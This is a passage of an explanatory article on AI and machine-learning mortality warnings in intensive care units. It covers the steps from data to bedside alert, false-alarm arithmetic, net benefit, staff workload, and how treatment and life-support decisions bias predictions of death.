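# Safety and reliability of AI warnings that an intensive-care patient may die

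## From a risk score to a warning at the bedside

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats a hospital's sickest patients, those whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs have failed or may soon fail. Some ICUs run software that uses the electronic health record to estimate each patient's probability of dying within a stated period, such as the next 48 hours. The component that makes the estimate is called a mortality model. An early-warning system consists of this model, a threshold, a message sent when a patient's estimate passes the threshold, and a procedure for what staff do next. A fault in any of these parts can make the warning useless or harmful, even if the model ranks patients accurately by risk.

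Staff and machines already monitor ICU patients. In *Recommendations on the structure, personal, and organization of intensive care units*, Waydhas, Riessen and colleagues (2023) recommend that German units have one nurse for every one to three patients, depending on how ill the patients are, and a doctor in the unit day and night. Bedside monitors track heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. (An alarm comes from a monitor or other device; an alert is a message that a predictive model triggers.) Nurses record urine output, drug doses and level of consciousness, and the laboratory adds blood results. Deaths are still common. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues counted 270,108 ICU deaths among 3.34 million patient encounters in nine countries,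 a rate of 8.1%. The rate ranged from 4.5% to 20.5% across ten groups of patients.

### Severity scores and the models that followed

Doctors have used scores to estimate ICU patients' risk of death since the early 1980s. The most common score for adults is the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE), whose history Soares and Dongelmans (2017) trace in *Why should we not use APACHE II for performance measurement and benchmarking?* APACHE converts clinical and laboratory values from the first 24 hours in the unit into points and a probability of dying in hospital. APACHE II, from 1985, used 12 variables and drew on data from 5,815 patients in 13 US hospitals; APACHE IV, from 2006, drew on more than 110,000 admissions in 45. The Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) also estimates the probability of dying in hospital. Its third version drew on data from 307 ICUs in 35 countries,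 according to *External validation of SAPS 3 and MPM0-III scores in 48,816 patients*.

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives zero to four points to each of six organ systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting). Its designers wanted to describe how organs fail over time, not to forecast death, but researchers have used it for forecasting anyway.

APACHE and SAPS serve mainly to compare groups. A manager divides a unit's death rate by the rate the score predicts for its patients. Moralez, Amado and colleagues (2025), in *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems*, give the example of a unit where 35% of patients died against a predicted 30%, a ratio of 1.17, or 17% more deaths than expected. They warn against applying the same score to one person. A predicted mortality of 30% means that about 30 of 100 similar patients will probably die, but the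 score does not separate those 30 well from the other 70. Scores also become less accurate over time, because an old formula overestimates the risk of death as treatment improves. Soares and Dongelmans report that the Dutch ICU registry dropped APACHE II from its feedback reports because it did not fit even after recalibration.

Machine learning allowed risk scores to use more data and update more often. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) dates the shift to the 2010s, when electronic records became widespread, computing power grew and researchers gained access to large public collections of ICU data. A program searches thousands of past stays for combinations of readings that preceded death, rather than assigning points from a fixed table. *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality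 prediction* (Britsch, Britsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from 9,786 ICU stays in Mannheim, Germany, which uses 131 inputs to estimate the risk of death within 48 hours and updates that estimate every day. The model in *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) updates every hour, and the one in *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) ran every 30 minutes in a children's ICU in Philadelphia.

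Three public databases support much of this research:

- MIMIC comes from a single Boston hospital, and the version that Zheng and colleagues used covers 2008 to 2019.
- The eICU database pools stays from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.
- AmsterdamUMCdb holds ICU records from a university hospital in the Netherlands.

Frequent updates turned the score into an estimate of one patient's risk at one moment, the use for which the older scores are least suited. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on checking clinical risk models for fairness, describes ICU doctors using a continuous mortality score to allocate resources, step up care, and prepare for conversations with families about the aims of treatment. Moralez and colleagues advise against using APACHE or SAPS for any of these purposes. A newer model may rank patients better, but its output is still a probability, and someone has to decide what to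 do about it.

### One patient, six links

In an invented example, a 70-year-old man is on his third night after emergency surgery. His blood pressure is slowly falling, and at two in the morning his nurse increases his dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

The new dose and the monitor readings have to enter the record before any model can use them. His last lactate, a blood value that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, dates from the previous morning. Data can also arrive late or not at all. During the 90-day run in Philadelphia, some requests to the record system failed and the software used the most recent stored copy instead, so a score with a new time stamp could be based on old readings. Britsch and colleagues excluded 16.7% of patient-days from their study because more than 30% of the inputs were missing. A working unit cannot exclude a patient whose data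 are missing, so he gets either an unreliable score or none.

Next the software fills the gaps. The Mannheim model carries forward the most recent value or, on the first day, inserts a typical value for patients with a similar diagnosis. *Prognostic significance of body temperature in the emergency department vs the ICU* describes how SAPS 3 assumes that a missing value is normal. Either rule would give this man a reassuring lactate, regardless of his current level. Zheng and colleagues fill many numerical gaps by drawing a line between the readings before and after. That works in stored records, but at three in the morning the six o'clock reading hasn't been taken yet, so a model may be less accurate at the bedside than it was on records filled this way.

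The model then computes a score. The Philadelphia system processed 550 variables for a unit of about 96 patients. The median run took eight minutes, but 18 runs (0.4%) took more than half an hour and were still going when the next run was due. Scores that arrive on time can still be wrong. The Philadelphia model was trained on stays between 2014 and 2020 but ran in 2026, and a model moved to another hospital may consistently overestimate or underestimate risk there.

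Suppose the man's estimated risk of dying within 48 hours is 12%. Britsch and colleagues derived two alert thresholds, 2.1% and 20%, and he would trigger an alert only under the lower one. A low threshold can produce more alerts than the staff can answer, while a high one can miss patients they could have helped. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which examines sepsis alerts with data from eight New York hospitals, points out that early-warning systems often set thresholds from the predictions alone, regardless of how many patients the staff have time to see.

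The message then has to reach someone who can use it. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, found five routes in hospitals: a pop-up window that staff must close before they can continue working, a dashboard, a list of high-risk patients, a link to a ready-made set of orders, and a page to particular people. A pop-up interrupts whoever happens to have the record open, while staff may overlook a dashboard because it doesn't interrupt anyone. Many systems also limit repeat alerts. The Philadelphia software sends no further alerts about a patient for 12 hours after each one. This spares staff many duplicates, but they get no second message if a new problem arises five hours later.

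Last, the doctor on duty responds, and may examine the man, order a new lactate and look for bleeding or infection. *KAISEN* lists closer monitoring, earlier blood-pressure drugs, earlier kidney support and an earlier talk with the family among the possible responses. The doctor may also dismiss the alert, perhaps because of alarm fatigue, which is a slower or weaker response after many warnings that needed no action. The opposite error is over-reliance, when someone follows a wrong score against their own better judgment. Sometimes a sensible response changes nothing, because no treatment will help or because the nurse acted an hour ago. The noradrenaline dose is one of the main inputs to the Mannheim model, so this man's score could have risen partly because the nurse had already noticed the problem and raised the dose.

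### How to measure a warning

The Mannheim results illustrate what the usual measures count. In that ICU, 4.5% of patient-days preceded a death in the unit within 48 hours. At this base rate, 45 of 1,000 hypothetical patients, each scored once on one day, would die in the unit within 48 hours. The table applies the published rates for each threshold to these 1,000 patients and rounds to whole patients.

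| | Alert from 2.1% risk | Alert from 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with an alert | 39 | 20 |
| Deaths without an alert | 6 | 25 |
| Other patients with an alert | 251 | 25 |
| Other patients without an alert | 704 | 930 |
| Sensitivity | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 73.7% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.7% | 45.2% |
| Alerts per day in a 10-bed unit | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the system flags, here 39 of 45 at the lower threshold and 20 of 45 at the higher one. Specificity is the share of the other 955 patients that it does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the patient's death within the period. It falls when the base rate falls, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Britsch and colleagues found the lower threshold by maximizing the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and the higher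 one by balancing PPV against sensitivity. They judged that the lower threshold alone produced too many alerts and the higher one alone missed too many deaths, so they used both to sort patients into low, intermediate and high risk.

The most common headline figure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On stays not used in its training, the Mannheim model reached 0.886, compared with 0.773 for a daily version of SAPS II and 0.719 for SOFA, though neither of the older scores was designed to predict death within 48 hours. The AUROC does not depend on the alert threshold, so it is 0.886 for both columns of the table, even though one threshold produces six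 times as many alerts as the other.

The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the estimated probabilities match how often patients die. Among patients with an estimated risk of 20%, for example, about one in five should die. *ICare-DT* (2026) tested forecasts of death within 48 hours on 11,498 stays from the eICU database. The forecasts ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.798, but the average forecast was 0.23%, while 2.6% of the patients died. Part of the gap arose because the model counted a death only if it happened before another event that it was also forecasting. Anyone who read those percentages as real risks would still have underestimated the average risk about elevenfold. Tweedy and colleagues consider imperfect calibration acceptable in a system that only triggers alerts at a threshold chosen in advance. That is reasonable as long as staff never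 see the percentage and the relationship between score and risk hasn't changed since the threshold was chosen.

Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff receive, usually per patient-day. The Philadelphia system averaged 0.21 alerts per patient-day, or roughly 20 a day in a unit of 96 patients. A PPV can mislead if it is reported without saying whether it counts alerts or admissions. In the Philadelphia system, 4% of alerts came 1 to 24 hours before an emergency, but 12% of admissions with any alert counted as successes, because one patient can set off many alerts and only one has to be timely.

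### Other events and other settings

A model that predicts death needs a definition of which deaths to include. In Mannheim, 15.6% of patients died in the ICU and 27.4% died before they left the hospital, but the model counts only deaths in the ICU. A patient who moves to a ward and dies there the next day is recorded as a survivor. Decisions to continue or withdraw life support also affect when patients die.

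Other models predict events that point more directly to a treatment. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and a sepsis alert points toward antibiotics. *KAISEN* stresses how steeply the risk of death rises with each hour of delay. Organ-failure models forecast, for example, that the circulation or the kidneys will soon need support. Staff have only minutes to respond to a cardiac arrest, so predicting one is useful only if the warning comes early enough for them to prevent it. The Philadelphia model combines several emergencies: resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an urgent injection of adrenaline, and unplanned insertion of a breathing tube. Staff carry out all of these, so the timing of the "event" depends partly on their judgment. A mortality alert gives neither a cause nor a treatment, so staff have to work out both.

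General wards used warning scores before ICUs used mortality alerts. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) traces these scores to a 1990 finding that 84% of patients with a cardiac arrest had visibly deteriorated in the eight hours before it. The Modified Early Warning Score and the later National Early Warning Score (NEWS) add up points for abnormal vital signs. Newer ward systems use machine learning. The system in *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* predicts either cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to the ICU, and the second outcome does not apply to patients already in the ICU.

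Evidence from wards, emergency departments and sepsis programs matters because few trials have tested mortality alerts inside ICUs. Amusa and colleagues found that most published reports of prediction models in live use concern sepsis. Some of this evidence probably applies to ICUs. Data feeds break in every department, and ICU nurses probably lose patience with false alerts too. Amusa and colleagues report that ward nurses at two Duke University hospitals ignored 86% of the alerts from a NEWS-based system.

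The benefits of ward alerts are harder to transfer to the ICU. *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission* reports that Japanese ICUs have one nurse for every two patients, while general wards have one for every seven or ten. On a ward, an alert can bring a doctor to a patient nobody has examined for hours, and the doctor can move that patient to intensive care. In the ICU, the nurse is usually a few steps away, the monitor is already sounding, and the patient may already be receiving the treatment that a ward alert would have prompted. A ward trial that finds fewer deaths is therefore weak evidence that a mortality alert would save lives in an ICU.

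## The arithmetic of false alarms

Most of a model's scores are for patients who will not have the predicted event soon. A small error rate among these scores can produce more false alerts than true ones, even when the model detects most events. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, can be calculated from sensitivity, specificity and the base rate.

Take n scores, of which a share p precede the event. The model flags n × p × sensitivity of them correctly. It also flags some of the other n × (1 − p) scores, a share equal to 1 − specificity, which is the false positive rate. PPV is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and n cancels out:

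PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Dividing true alerts by false ones gives a version that is easier to use by hand:

true alerts / false alerts = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here p / (1 − p) depends only on the patients, while sensitivity / (1 − specificity) depends on how well the model separates patients who die from those who survive at the chosen threshold.

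### A 20-bed unit

Every hour, the model in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* estimates the risk that an ICU patient will die, start a drug that raises blood pressure, or go on a ventilator within 24 hours. In stored records from Boston, 2.8% of these estimates preceded such an event, so p / (1 − p) is about 1 to 35. At the published threshold, sensitivity was 26.6% and specificity 97.7%, so sensitivity / (1 − specificity) is 0.266 / 0.023, or about 11.6. Multiplying the two ratios gives one true alert for every three false ones, or a PPV of 25%.

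A 20-bed unit with the same base rate would produce 480 scores a day, about 13 of them before an event. The published model would flag about 4 of those 13, along with 11 of the other 467.

A unit would probably want to catch more than a quarter of these warning hours. A hypothetical model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 11 of the 13 scores but also 47 of the others, so its PPV would be 19%. Even 80% sensitivity may be too high an assumption. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, an economic analysis of ICU mortality prediction, uses a sensitivity of 55.1% from a system in use. The hypothetical model would need a specificity of 97.7% for half of its alerts to be right. The published model reaches that specificity only at a threshold where it misses almost three quarters of the warning hours.

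*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea whose median respondent wanted a PPV of at least 28.5%. At a base rate of 2.8%, reaching that PPV requires a sensitivity about 14 times the false positive rate. The published model's sensitivity is 11.6 times its false positive rate, and the assumed model's is 8 times.

The AUROC does not show how the base rate affects PPV. It is calculated from sensitivity, which is a share of the events, and the false positive rate, which is a share of the non-events, so it does not depend on the relative size of the two groups. The assumed model's PPV would be 47% if the base rate rose to 10% and about 7% if it fell to 1%, but its AUROC would be the same in both cases.

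The graph used to calculate the AUROC also makes false alerts look rare, because its horizontal axis runs from a false positive rate of 0% to one of 100%. An increase from 2.3% to 10% covers less than a twelfth of that axis, but it raises the number of false alerts in the 20-bed unit from 11 a day to 47. Much of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that no unit would use. At a false positive rate of 50%, for example, staff would get 233 false alerts a day.

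### Alerts, patients and admissions

The assumed model's scores cross its threshold nearly 60 times a day in a unit with 20 patients. Running a model more often multiplies its false alerts, even if each score is as accurate as before. With a false positive rate of 10%, a stable patient would trigger an average of 0.1 false alerts a day if scored daily, 2.4 if scored hourly and 4.8 if scored every half hour. If the hourly errors were independent, 92% of stable patients would have at least one false alert within 24 hours. Real errors cluster because, for example, a patient with long-standing kidney disease may score high hour after hour. Clustering concentrates the false alerts on fewer patients, but the total stays the same.

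A PPV depends on whether it is calculated per alert or per patient. Suppose six patients trigger alerts in one week. One deteriorates after ten alerts, and the other five trigger two alerts each and recover. The PPV is 50% per alert (10 of 20) but 17% per patient (1 of 6). If the deteriorating patient instead triggers one alert and the other five trigger ten each, the PPV per patient is still 17%, but the PPV per alert is 2% (1 of 51). In the Philadelphia children's ICU, the PPV was also lower per alert than per admission.

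Counting by patient also gives different results from counting by ICU stay, because some people return. The Boston records contain 74,822 ICU stays by 61,437 people. If a woman has a false alert in one stay and a true alert in another, that counts as one success out of one patient, or one success out of two stays.

The base rate also depends on what a study counts. In the Boston study, 48% of stays included at least one of the three events, compared with 2.8% of hourly scores. Some of those events probably happened before scoring began, six hours into the stay. Counting patients instead of scores raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, because only one of a patient's many scores has to cross the threshold.

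*Development of continuous warning system for timely prediction of septic shock* shows how a high base rate can keep the PPV up despite many false alarms. Septic shock is sepsis with a failing circulation. When a single warning was enough to count a patient as flagged, the system had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 48%, so more than half of the patients without shock received at least one warning. The PPV was still 52% because about 37% of the patients in the test had shock (calculated from the other figures), a base rate that few hospital populations reach.

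Counting flagged patients rather than warnings can also understate the workload for staff. The model in *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* estimates the risk of death within seven days for people who have received a donor's blood stem cells. The study counted a patient as flagged if the estimate exceeded 50% at least once in the first 100 days. Sensitivity was 73%, specificity was 92%, and about one patient was wrongly flagged for each one correctly flagged. A patient whose estimate exceeded 50% on 20 days would count once, although staff could have received 20 warnings.

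### Ways to cut false alerts

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alert threshold, but the system then misses more deaths. *Has the Flood Entered the Basement?*, a review of machine learning in laboratory medicine, describes a system by Ye and colleagues that predicts deaths among hospital inpatients. Of the 99 patients in its high-risk group, 68 died, a PPV of 69%. The other 187 of the 255 patients who died were outside that group. A higher threshold also delays some of the alerts that remain. If a patient's estimated risk is 5% at midnight and rises by three percentage points an hour, an hourly score passes a 10% threshold at 2 a.m. but doesn't reach a 20% threshold until 5 a.m.

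Another remedy is a refractory period, a pause in alerts after each one is sent, such as the 12 hours used in Philadelphia. This limits each bed to about two alerts a day, so a 20-bed unit would receive at most about 40, however often the model ran. A shorter pause would let more duplicate alerts through, but it would reduce the time during which a new problem triggers no alert.

Refractory periods can also lower the PPV per alert, even if the system misses no more events. A deteriorating patient's score may stay above the threshold for hours, while false crossings may be brief and scattered. If one patient has 11 true crossings in a row, the refractory period reduces them to a single alert, but 20 false crossings by 20 different patients would all remain. A PPV calculated from raw threshold crossings therefore doesn't predict the PPV of the alerts that staff receive.

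A two-stage system checks each flagged patient again before it sends an alert. Suppose this check keeps 80% of the assumed model's true alerts and 30% of its false ones. The unit would then get about 9 true and 14 false alerts a day instead of 11 and 47. PPV would double to 38%, but sensitivity would fall from 80% to 64%, because the check discards some true alerts and cannot recover events the model missed. A check that waits for another score or a new blood test also delays the alert.

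*Artificial Intelligence-powered tiered early warning framework addressing high false alarm rates* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, AI-TEW, which predicts in-hospital death among emergency department patients. The study used 174,292 visits to three hospitals in China and the United States. A machine learning model estimates each patient's risk, and a set of thresholds then sorts patients into tiers. This raised PPV from 9.8–18.8%, depending on the hospital, to 32.5–40.5%. A large language model then interprets the factors behind each patient's score to filter out spurious alerts, which increased PPV by another 11.5% in external validation.

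More than 98% of the patients in AI-TEW's low-risk tier survived, but this is less reassuring than it seems because few patients in this population die, often fewer than 5% of those admitted from the emergency department. If 50 of 1,000 patients die, and the low-risk tier contains 900 of the 1,000 with 98% survival, then 18 patients in that tier die, more than a third of all the deaths. The value of a tiered system depends on the share of deaths that occur in its low-risk tier as much as on the PPV of its top tier.

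### Net benefit and decision curves

All of these remedies trade false alerts for missed or late events, so a hospital has to judge how bad each error is. Net benefit makes that judgment explicit:

net benefit = true positives / n − w × false positives / n

The weight w is the harm of one false alert divided by the benefit of one true alert. If a unit would accept up to nine false alerts to catch one event, w is 1/9. *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (2019) explains that the weight also determines the risk threshold for sending an alert, which is w / (1 + w), or 10% when w is 1/9. Among patients with a 10% risk, there are nine false alerts for each true one, so the harm and benefit are equal. At any higher risk, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

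The table shows the 20-bed unit's net benefit per day under each of three weights. The benefit is measured in true alerts and is not divided by the 480 scores.

| False alerts accepted per true alert | Matching risk threshold | Published model | Assumed model | Alert at every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 2.4 | 5.6 | −38.4 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 1.4 | 1.4 | −79.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.0 | −4.8 | −142.1 |

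A unit that accepts nine false alerts per true one should prefer the assumed model, despite its lower PPV. If the unit accepts only five, the two models are equally good. If it accepts only three, the published model is no better than having no alerts, and the assumed model is worse.

The table keeps each model's sensitivity and specificity fixed to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A decision curve plots net benefit as the alert threshold and w change together. It also shows the net benefit of alerting for no one, which is always zero, and of alerting for everyone. A model is useful only where its curve is above both of these lines.

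A hospital needs calibrated risk estimates to use the matching risk threshold directly. The published model sends an alert at a score of 0.47, but only 25% of the scores above 0.47 preceded an event. Rescaling every score with a single number reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.21 to 0.02, although that number came from the same records used for the test.

A higher AUROC can bring only a small gain in net benefit. *Complex models, marginal benefits* compared ways to predict death within 24 hours in 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals. A machine learning model that used vital signs, laboratory results and medical history had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.902 for the ward score NEWS. At the most favorable threshold, its net benefit was higher by only 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients.

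The study later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* with a slightly smaller set of admissions. Yesil (2026) summarizes that version in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*. The machine learning model gained at most 0.9 correct identifications per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable.

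One reason to expect such a restriction to help is that it raises the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, the assumed model's PPV would be 47% instead of 19% if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. They might not, because high-risk patients are more alike than patients in general. The restriction also has a drawback. Even a gain of 0.9 per 10,000 patients amounts to 90 per million, and a patient who deteriorates from a low NEWS would get no machine learning alert until the simpler score had already risen. The Danish study used past records, and no hospital in it limited its alerts in this way. Many ICU patients would probably have a NEWS of 7 or more, so the larger gain may be more relevant to an ICU, but the study didn't test that.

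### How many alerts staff can answer

Net benefit weights every false alert equally. This is unrealistic when staff run out of time, because a false alert can then displace a visit to someone who needed it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* simulates this problem using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. One physician assistant covers 200 patients for an eight-hour shift and has time to check between 10 and 100 of them. Without an alert, each patient has a 10% chance of a check being requested, for instance by another clinician. With an alert, the chance is 60%. If there are more requests than the assistant can handle, the simulation randomly selects which of these patients get a check. The aim is to reach as many patients as possible who are about to develop sepsis.

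If the threshold is too low, alerts about low-risk patients crowd out more urgent ones. A threshold that is too high leaves the assistant with time left over, and a very high one can also waste scarce time because requests about unflagged patients take up most of the checks. The best policy is to flag the larger of two numbers of patients: the number at which the expected requests just fill the shift, and the number at which the average check is most likely to find sepsis. For the sepsis score sold by Epic, a maker of health-record software, the formula gives 16 flagged patients when the assistant can make 20 checks and 80 when the assistant can make 60.

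A fixed threshold cannot adapt in this way. With thresholds that always flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients, the assistant reached up to 40% fewer sepsis patients in time than with the best threshold. The best choice of model also depended on how many checks the assistant could make. Epic's score had a higher AUROC than a rival model (0.826 versus 0.806), but when the assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, using the rival reached up to 22.8% more sepsis patients. The rival placed more sepsis cases near the top of its ranking, which is where the threshold has to be set when time is short.

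These percentages depend on guesses about behavior. The 10% and 60% came from consulting a clinician at the hospitals, not from measurement, and the 60% stays the same however many alerts there are. With time for 100 checks, the formula would flag 160 of the 200 patients. Staff receiving that many alerts would probably answer a smaller share of them. The result also comes from sepsis care with one assistant for 200 patients. Ratigan and colleagues cite an average of 11.8 patients per doctor in US ICUs, where a nurse is also close by. Patients there are probably much more likely to be checked without an alert, so the alert would add less.

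A hospital can account for workload without a full simulation. *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (2026) plots the alert rate at each threshold alongside PPV and sensitivity, so managers can see the likely workload before they choose one.

Ratigan and colleagues combine workload, PPV and costs in a single measure for comparing models, the partial VOROS (volume over the ROC surface). Each threshold is a point on the graph of sensitivity against the false positive rate. A minimum PPV rules out every point below a line through the origin, and a maximum number of alerts rules out every point above a downward-sloping line. For each plausible ratio between the costs of a false alert and a missed event, they find the model's lowest-cost threshold in the remaining region. They then calculate how much of that region has a higher cost than this threshold,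 and average the result over the cost ratios. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The separate limits matter because weighing harms alone can justify a very large number of alerts. One of the paper's scenarios assumes that a missed deterioration is 20 to 40 times as bad as a false alert. By the net-benefit formula, that would justify an alert at any risk above about 2.4% to 4.8%. The same scenario requires a PPV of at least 50% and allows alerts for no more than 10% of patients, which rules out most thresholds that low.

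Their reanalysis of *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* shows how these limits can change a ranking. The original study tested how well scores predicted death or transfer to an ICU within 24 hours, using 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut. NEWS outperformed its successor, NEWS2, and a commercial score, the Rothman Index. With the partial VOROS, NEWS2 did best when staff wanted a high PPV and could answer few alerts. The Rothman Index did best when they could answer few alerts but would accept a lower PPV, and NEWS did best when they could answer alerts on more than 5% of cases.

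Ratigan and colleagues also used the measure to choose among models that predict in-hospital death from a patient's first 48 hours in the ICU. On the Boston records, with loose limits, the model chosen this way had an average cost of 0.261 on new patients, compared with 0.303 for the model chosen by a partial AUROC. With strict limits, the two methods tied. An older version of the measure that ignores PPV and capacity matched the new one under loose limits but did worse under strict ones. The advantage was therefore modest, and using the measure requires staff to quantify costs, which they may find hard. A model that meets a limit on one set of patients may also miss it on another. In the multi-hospital eICU database, some models that had reached a PPV of 50% on the patients used to choose them fell to about 44% on other patients.

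## How treatment and care decisions distort predictions of death

PPV and net benefit count an alert as true if the patient dies and false if the patient survives. But survival in an ICU depends partly on what staff do before and after the score. A mortality model learns from treated patients, so it estimates the risk of death under the care that similar patients received in the past. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls this the risk "under current care". It can be far lower than the risk without treatment, and it doesn't show how much any further treatment would help.

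### Treatment that makes dangerous conditions look safe

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known example, which comes from pneumonia care in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each factor. Another method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

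Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to the ICU, where treatment worked well. If a hospital had used the rule that asthma lowers risk to keep these patients out of the ICU, it would have withheld the treatment that lowered their death rate.

The researchers knew several ways to correct what the neural networks had learned about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't inspect them for similar patterns. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but which let them change a single weight by hand. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer, readable model on 9,847 of the old cases, and it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with the last two conditions also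 got earlier and more aggressive care, but they didn't confirm it. Correcting a model by hand works only if someone notices that a pattern is implausible, which is much harder when the model has hundreds of inputs.

Care decisions also affect a model's inputs. The newer pneumonia model gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. In Bern, staff ordered more laboratory tests after alerts. If alerts change which tests staff order, a missing value no longer means what it did in the training data.

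Including treatment as an input doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a New Zealand model that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For one hypothetical woman who takes blood pressure drugs, the estimate is 11%. Changing only the answer about the drugs to "no" lowers it to 8%. The difference probably comes from a history of high blood pressure rather than from the drugs. That history raises the risk and leads doctors to prescribe the drugs, but the model doesn't include it. The same error could occur with noradrenaline in an ICU. A user who set the dose to zero in the model might see a lower predicted risk of death, although stopping the drug could kill the patient.

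Some researchers instead train a model only on patients who received a treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on a heart-lung machine. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to connect. Such data can't show how the same patients would have done without the machine.

A high risk of death therefore doesn't imply a large benefit from intervention. Suppose a treatment lowers one patient's risk from 90% to 88% and another's from 30% to 15%. A mortality alert gives priority to the first patient, but the second patient's risk falls by more than seven times as many percentage points. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about heart-lung machines. A patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have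 a transplant may gain nothing from the machine, while a transplant recipient with a high risk of death may still benefit. A low risk also doesn't mean that staff can safely do less, since the patient's current treatment may be the only reason the score is low.

### Decisions to limit life support

Many patients die in an ICU after staff and families agree to limit treatment. Under a do-not-resuscitate order, staff do not try to restart the heart, and a comfort-measures order limits care to relieving suffering. *Code status orders in patients admitted to the intensive care unit* reports on 459 ICU patients with COVID-19. Of the 147 who died in hospital, 95% had a do-not-resuscitate order when they died, 75% had a comfort-measures order, and 63% had a change in their orders on the day of death. Many of them would probably have died soon anyway, but a model that predicts death within 48 hours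 is partly predicting when people will make these decisions.

ICUs differ widely in how often they limit treatment. In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026) compared actual deaths among 136,236 US admissions from 2014 and 2015 with those predicted by APACHE IVa, a version of the APACHE severity score that does not account for orders limiting treatment. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.62 for patients with full treatment, 1.17 for those with limits on resuscitation and 1.87 for those with comfort-measures orders. In the last group, the score predicted that 39.6% would die, and 74.1% did.

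Part of this contrast probably reflects illness that the score missed, since doctors limit treatment for patients they expect to die. But whether treatment was limited also depended on the unit. Across 162 ICUs, the share of patients with a treatment limit on the first day ranged from zero to 27.5%. After patients were weighted to balance 12 characteristics, the fifth of units with the highest rates limited treatment for 16.5% of patients, compared with 5.7% in the lowest fifth. A model trained in the highest fifth could overestimate the risk of death for equally ill patients in the lowest.

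An older and much smaller study, *Influence of resuscitation status on the performance of APACHE III*, added do-not-resuscitate orders to three scores for 2,596 patients and found no significant improvement. The AUROC of APACHE IV rose from 0.861 to 0.868. Nyambod and colleagues found a similar rise, from 0.866 to 0.876, but their larger sample made it statistically significant. In both studies, adding these orders barely changed the overall ranking of patients. The scores could still have a large error for the few patients who have the strictest orders.

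Every way of handling deaths that follow a decision to stop treatment has a drawback. If developers count them like any other deaths, the model learns the unit's end-of-life practices. If they exclude these patients, they lose data on many of the sickest. If they add orders to stop treatment as an input, the risk score jumps only after staff have made the decision, when a warning is no use.

### How alerts change their own accuracy

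Once a system is in use, its alerts can change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 100 would die under usual care. Another 40 die among the 900 unflagged patients. The table compares what happens if the alerts have no effect, save 20 of the 60, or lead staff to withdraw care from 20 flagged patients who would have lived. For the AUROC, the alert is a score with only two values, flagged or unflagged.

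| | No effect | 20 patients saved | Care withdrawn from 20 who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 60 | 40 | 80 |
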